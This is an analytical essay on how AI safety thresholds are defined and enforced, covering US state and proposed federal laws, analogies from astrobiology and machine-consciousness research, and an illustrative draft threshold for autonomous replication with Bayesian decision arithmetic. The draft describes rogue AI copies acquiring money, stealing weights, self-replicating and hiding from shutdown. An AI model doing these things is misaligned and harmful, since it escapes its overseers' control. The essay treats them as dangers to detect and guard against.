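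The law requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide which abilities make a model dangerous, instead of defining those abilities itself, and it holds the developer to its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that violations can cost up to $1 million each, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. So the vague words in company policies now have legal consequences. That could make companies take them more seriously, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because it is hard to prove that anyone broke a promise to respond to "significant" risks appropriately.

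Anthropic covers its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy. In the voluntary policy, it states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it. This lets the company set more ambitious goals there without necessarily making each one a legal duty. Readers need both documents to distinguish Anthropic's legal duties from its voluntary commitments.

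New York's legislature passed a much stronger standard in 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The final version drops that ban and stays close to California's approach. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a news site, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish frameworks from January 2027 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

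Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits' value will depend on the standard auditors must apply. If that standard is the company's own framework, a developer with a vague one will find the audit easy to pass. Anthropic's yearly compliance review already has this limit, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

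### Who has to prove what

The same uncertain evidence leads to different results under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Not met, unless they observe or expect a doubling | Staff and outside reviewers, who can object but not overrule |
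| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | AGI not reached | The panel, by refusing to verify it |
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ calculations | The European Commission | The extra duties apply | The developer, before the Commission and then in court |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, using its own thresholds | The state has to show a violation | The state's attorney general, in court |

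Only the EU puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did when the company released Claude Opus 4. This approach suits duties such as testing and reporting, which are a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. It would be harder to defend for a ban, because a developer can rarely prove that a model is safe, and a ban that required such proof before it was lifted might never end.

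The table also shows who can't challenge a decision. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but Anthropic had no duty to act on it. The people a dangerous model might harm have no formal role in any of the four.

### The federal proposals

In late 2026 members of Congress proposed three plans, none of which is law, that would move the decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

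The three federal proposals differ in how much they require before anyone has found a danger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so uncertainty would delay the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which would leave more to the regulator's judgement about each model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Liability is the purest kind of standard, because nobody defines a dangerous capability in advance and a court looks at what happened. That might work well for an ordinary cyberattack, but it comes too late for a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

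To approve or block models, a regulator needs a definition of which ones are advanced or dangerous. A compute threshold is easy to apply but misses models that reach the same capabilities with less compute. A definition based on harm covers those models, but the regulator needs enough evidence and expertise to apply it to an unreleased model in time. Evaluators inside the companies would help, because they could see what METR had to leave out of its public assessment.

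The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a similar speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, among Amodei's principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely. If the limit in October 2026 had been twice the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, could not have shown whether the company was exceeding it. Anthropic could then have continued if the law required the regulator to prove a violation, but would have had to slow down if the law required the company to prove its compliance.

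## Combining the three forms in one threshold

Hospitals have to decide when a patient on a ventilator has died, and they can't wait for a philosophical definition of life. Physicians argued about this for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ended the argument by choosing a working criterion rather than discovering one. They judged irreversibility to be the most important property for their purposes, and so adopted the death of the whole brain.

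Scientists who look for life on other planets, or for consciousness in machines, also have to act on uncertain evidence without an agreed definition. Someone drafting a capability threshold can borrow some of their methods.

### Looking for life without defining it

Cleland replaces a definition of life with a set of tentative criteria. Meeting one only means that something deserves a closer look, and scientists can drop a criterion when they learn more. For instance, some bacteria grow chains of tiny magnetite crystals that they use as compasses. The crystals are unusually pure and uniform, so when researchers reported similar ones in a Martian meteorite in 1996, they had good reason to investigate. Others later made comparable crystals without any bacteria, which weakened the criterion.

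The Viking landers found an anomaly of the kind Cleland wants scientists to pursue. When the team gave Martian soil a second dose of nutrients, any microbes in it should have released more gas. Instead, about 30% of the gas from the first dose disappeared. Nobody had predicted this, whether they expected life or not, yet most scientists soon looked only for a nonliving explanation.

NASA's *Life Detection Ladder*, which Marc Neveu and colleagues published in 2018, is a more practical list. According to NASA's *Climbing the Ladder to Life Detection*, it has 15 features, sorted roughly from the strongest evidence of life to the easiest to measure. Darwinian evolution, the core of the NASA definition, is on the top rung, but Neveu and colleagues considered it impractical to measure on a space mission. Missions have to look for features on lower rungs, such as amino acids or Benner's molecules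 with a repeating charge. The ladder also includes estimates of how likely a false positive and a false negative would be for each feature. NASA invites scientists to suggest changes.

A mission also needs a way to report how strong its evidence is. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* that life detection is a matter of degree, and that scientists should agree on standards before results come in. Their example is a seven-level scale, Confidence of Life Detection. The table applies it to the Martian meteorite, which Green and colleagues assessed, and to phosphine gas in the atmosphere of Venus, which Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) assessed in *Life on the Edge*.

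| Level | What scientists have done | Martian meteorite | Phosphine on Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found a signal that life is known to produce | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination | Yes | Yes, cautiously |
| 3 | Shown that life could produce the signal in that environment | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Shown that all known nonliving sources are implausible there | No | Arguably |
| 5 | Found a second, independent signal | No | No |
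| 6 | Ruled out other explanations that people proposed after the announcement | No | No |
| 7 | Predicted further signs of life there and found them | No | No |

A finding can move down the scale as well as up, for example if somebody later discovers contamination. Arthur and colleagues warn that the public may misread level 2, because confidence that a signal is real is different from confidence that life produced it. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. An evaluator who is 95% sure that a model's score is accurate may be much less sure that the model is dangerous.

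Astrobiologists haven't all adopted the same scale. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) proposed a shared framework and a protocol for reporting results. A National Academies committee thought it would be difficult to get everyone to adopt any single framework, but found the report's five guiding questions valuable. AI companies might likewise agree on which questions a determination has to answer long before they agree on a threshold.

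AI developers shouldn't copy this approach's starting assumption. *An Alternative Approach for Assessing Biogenicity* points out that scientists assume a sample is lifeless until the evidence shows otherwise, so their methods mainly guard against false alarms. Arthur and colleagues defend this for distant planets, because there are many to check and even one confirmed case would improve every later search. But a developer can't make up for missing a dangerous model by catching a different one.

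### Indicators drawn from rival theories

Researchers who study consciousness can't agree on a theory either. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took five scientific theories and asked what a computer system would need in order to be conscious if each were true. One theory links consciousness to recurrent processing, in which later stages feed back into earlier ones, so an evaluator can check whether an AI system has such loops. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the group derived 14 indicators in this way. The group concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

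According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Butlin and colleagues recommend using the 14 indicators to update one's confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a definition. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose a theory first. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), by the research group Rethink Priorities, takes this further by combining more than 200 indicators across 13 competing views in one statistical model.

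The same method would suit automated AI research, where people disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back faster researchers. Evaluators should mainly measure how much labour AI adds, but if the shortage will hold researchers back, they should also measure how long ideas that are ready to test wait for computing power. A company can take both measurements while the disagreement continues.

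A long list of indicators can still mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Butlin and colleagues assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they adopted this as a working hypothesis, not an established fact, because it lets researchers test the question. If consciousness requires living tissue, a computer could have all 14 indicators without being conscious.

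Indicators also don't settle what anyone should do about a system that has, say, nine of them. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) tries to address this by attaching protective duties to different amounts of evidence.

In both fields, people use a theory to decide what matters and a list to decide what to look for, but treat neither as the definition. A capability threshold also needs a reference case for results the list leaves unclear, and someone with the authority to decide.

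### A draft threshold for autonomous operation

The draft below is only an illustration. No company uses it, and its numbers are invented.

1. Harm. The purpose of this threshold is to prevent an AI system from running outside anyone's control and contributing to more than 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

2. Threshold. A system is over the threshold if, once outside its developer's control, it could replace its copies at least as fast as people would shut them down. Evaluators assume that hosting companies remove rogue software as quickly as they did in 2026.

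3. Early warning. A review starts automatically if the system succeeds at least once in ten tries on a difficult task in any three of these areas: getting money and computing power, obtaining its own weights, installing itself on other computers, and continuing to run there. A review also starts if the system copies itself without permission in ordinary use, or if a tester reports a result that nobody can explain.

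4. Reference case. If the tests leave the answer unclear, evaluators compare the system with pairs of experienced system administrators. Each pair tries to keep a program running for 90 days in a closed test network, paying for computers with money it earns from simulated customers, while an opposing team tries to shut the program down. If the system lasts as long as the median pair, that is strong evidence that it is over the threshold.

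5. Decision. The director of the national AI testing institute decides within 30 days and publishes the reasons. The director treats the threshold as met if the probability that the system is over it exceeds 1 in 11.

6. Safeguards. During a review, the developer gives the system no new users and no unmonitored internet access. If the threshold is met, the developer must also protect the weights from theft, including by the system itself, and rehearse a shutdown of rogue copies with hosting companies.

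The second clause contains the theory. Suppose a rogue copy survives for 20 days on average and needs 25 days to earn enough money to set up another. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors, so 1,000 copies become 800, then 640, and eventually die out. If it needs only 10 days, each copy leaves two successors and the number keeps doubling. Copying alone is not enough to cross this threshold, so the Fudan University experiment couldn't have shown that a model had crossed it.

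A single copy that hides so well that nobody ever shuts it down is also over the threshold, even if it never replicates. A checklist of replication tasks could easily miss it.

The early-warning clause requires three areas out of four because a human accomplice might supply the fourth. If a company publishes a model's weights, for example, the model doesn't need to steal them. This clause will cause false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's RepliBench results could well have triggered a review, although the UK AI Security Institute saw no credible threat. That review would have required a month of work and delayed adding users, which is acceptable for a warning that no one can argue away.

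### Deciding when nobody is sure

The figure of 1 in 11 comes from comparing the two errors. Suppose a missed crossing does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and call the probability that the system is over the threshold p. Declaring the threshold unmet has an expected cost of 10 × p, while declaring it met has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). These are equal when

10p = 1 − p, so p = 1/11, or about 9%

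Above that probability, the safeguards do less expected harm than going without them.

Suppose the director initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is over the threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of systems over the threshold would pass a certain test, compared with 10% of systems below it. A pass is therefore six times as likely for a system over the threshold. If the system passes, the director multiplies the odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 5%.

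| Harm of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Act above | Before the test (10%) | After a pass (40%) | After a fail (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 10 times as great | 9% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 100 times as great | 1% | Act | Act | Act |

In the middle row, the director would have to act even without a test, because 10% is more than 9%, so the test can change the decision only if the system fails it. In the other two rows, the result can't change the decision, so the institute should save its money or find a better test.

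The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on uncertain inputs. Evaluators can estimate the 10% pass rate by running the test on older systems that are almost certainly below the threshold. The 60% rate is much harder to estimate because nobody has a collection of systems known to be above the threshold. Arthur and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the search for alien life. Scientists can use physics to calculate which gases a lifeless planet might produce, but they know little about what alien organisms would have to do.

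The decision also depends on the starting probability. After the same pass, a director who began at 2% would end at 11% and act, while one who began at 1% would end at 6% and not act. The director should therefore publish the starting probability, the strength assigned to each test and the assumed costs, so that critics can replace any figure they dispute and see whether the decision changes.

### When two tests overlap

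Suppose the system then passes a second test, which systems above the threshold are also six times as likely to pass as systems below it. We can multiply the odds by six again, raising the probability from 40% to 80%, only if the tests are independent. This means that, among systems on the same side of the threshold, those that pass one test are no more likely to pass the other.

Arthur and colleagues use oxygen and ozone to show why this matters. Ozone forms from oxygen, so an astronomer who has found oxygen on a planet shouldn't be surprised to find ozone too, whether or not anything lives there. Finding a large, complex polymer would add much more evidence of life.

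If two tests both measure whether a system can set up servers, passing the second adds little evidence once the system has passed the first. Suppose a system that passed the first test has a 40% probability of being over the threshold. Among systems that passed the first test, 90% of those over the threshold also pass the second, but so do 60% of those below it. Systems over the threshold are then only 1.5 times as likely to pass the second test, so a second pass raises the probability from 40% to 50%. If the tests overlap completely, the probability stays at 40%. An evaluator who already has one server test would learn more from testing whether the system can survive while an opposing team hunts for it.

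With twenty tests, nobody can keep track of the overlaps by hand. For thresholds on AI-enabled cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as how skilled a model is, and each arrow shows how one node affects the probabilities of another. In the server example, a node for skill with servers would have arrows to both test results. A pass on the first test raises the estimate of that skill, which makes a pass on the second more likely, so the network doesn't count the same evidence twice when the second pass comes.

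Jackson and colleagues describe what such a network would need for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. They propose nodes for how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work they automate and how many attacks they launch. Published studies can inform the probabilities. In one, 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated, personalised messages, about the same share as for messages written by human experts, while 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. Where no such studies exist, experts supply estimates, which are weighted by the experts' confidence.

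Users can also run the network backwards to see which combinations of events would most likely lead to an intolerable outcome, or vary one node at a time to see which matters most. To test the network, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving it only data from before a known incident, such as the Chinese spying campaign of 2025, and checking whether it predicts what happened.

They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that the security companies that publish much of it may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. A single company would probably do better with a page of published odds that it keeps current than with a large network it doesn't maintain. A government institute that tests many companies' models could spread the cost of maintaining a large network.

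### Changing the threshold

Each part of the draft will go out of date at a different speed. The tests may last only months, while the harm clause could stay the same for years. So the institute might review the tests every six months, the reference case every year and the harm clause every three years. Fixed review dates make it harder for a company to argue for new wording in the week before a launch.

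When evaluators replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same system at least once. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a weaker system or a harder test. If the system had already set off the alarm under the old test, the review would go ahead.

Before changing the threshold itself, the developer would have to judge its most capable current system under both published wordings. This step would have made Anthropic's July revision easier to trust.

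| Old wording | New wording | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | The new wording takes effect and the safeguards stay |
| Not met | Not met | The new wording takes effect |
| Not met | Met | The new wording takes effect and the safeguards begin at once |
| Met | Not met | The safeguards stay until the director accepts evidence that they are unnecessary |

Under the last row, a company can correct a bad threshold but must wait to benefit from the change. It would also have to explain the change, which developers haven't always done. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not say why.

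Finally, nobody could change the wording during a review. If an alarm was silly, the director could rule the system below the threshold and fix the test afterwards.

### Discretion and rewriting

A critic of this design could say that each added layer gives somebody another chance to reach the answer they want. A system either passes a plain checklist or doesn't, but under the draft, a director who would rather not act can start from 1% instead of 10%, or decide that the administrators in the reference case were unusually good.

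That is true, and it is a reason to use simpler rules for simple duties. A developer doesn't need a director and a probability to work out whether it must notify a regulator about a large training run. But the drafters of a checklist also use discretion when they choose the tests and the pass mark. The draft puts some important matters outside the company's control: the review starts automatically, doubtful cases lead to safeguards, and the person who decides doesn't sell the system. The layers also have an order, so if the tests and the reference case conflict, the director has to decide which is better evidence about the second clause. The Viking scientists, by contrast, had two conflicting tests and hadn't agreed on what either was evidence for.

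The director might still give in to pressure, particularly from a government that wants its country's AI companies to win. Publishing the numbers would help outsiders notice this but wouldn't prevent it.

The other worry is that a company will rewrite a threshold once its model has crossed it. In August 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expected Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected them to act if a model was obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, because people rushing to release a model will find excuses.

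Mowshowitz doesn't want thresholds to be permanent. If companies could never loosen a rule, they would avoid writing strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending, and thinks companies should accept some real burdens from rules they now consider mistaken. The draft keeps the burden small for a false early warning, which leads only to a short review. The burden would be greater after a formal crossing, because the safeguards would stay in place while the director considered the evidence.

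None of this can bind a company that adopts the draft voluntarily, because the company could delete every clause, including the one about the director. Outsiders would at least see the deletion. To prevent it, either the company would have to sign a contract that the institute could enforce, or lawmakers would have to require the procedure by law.
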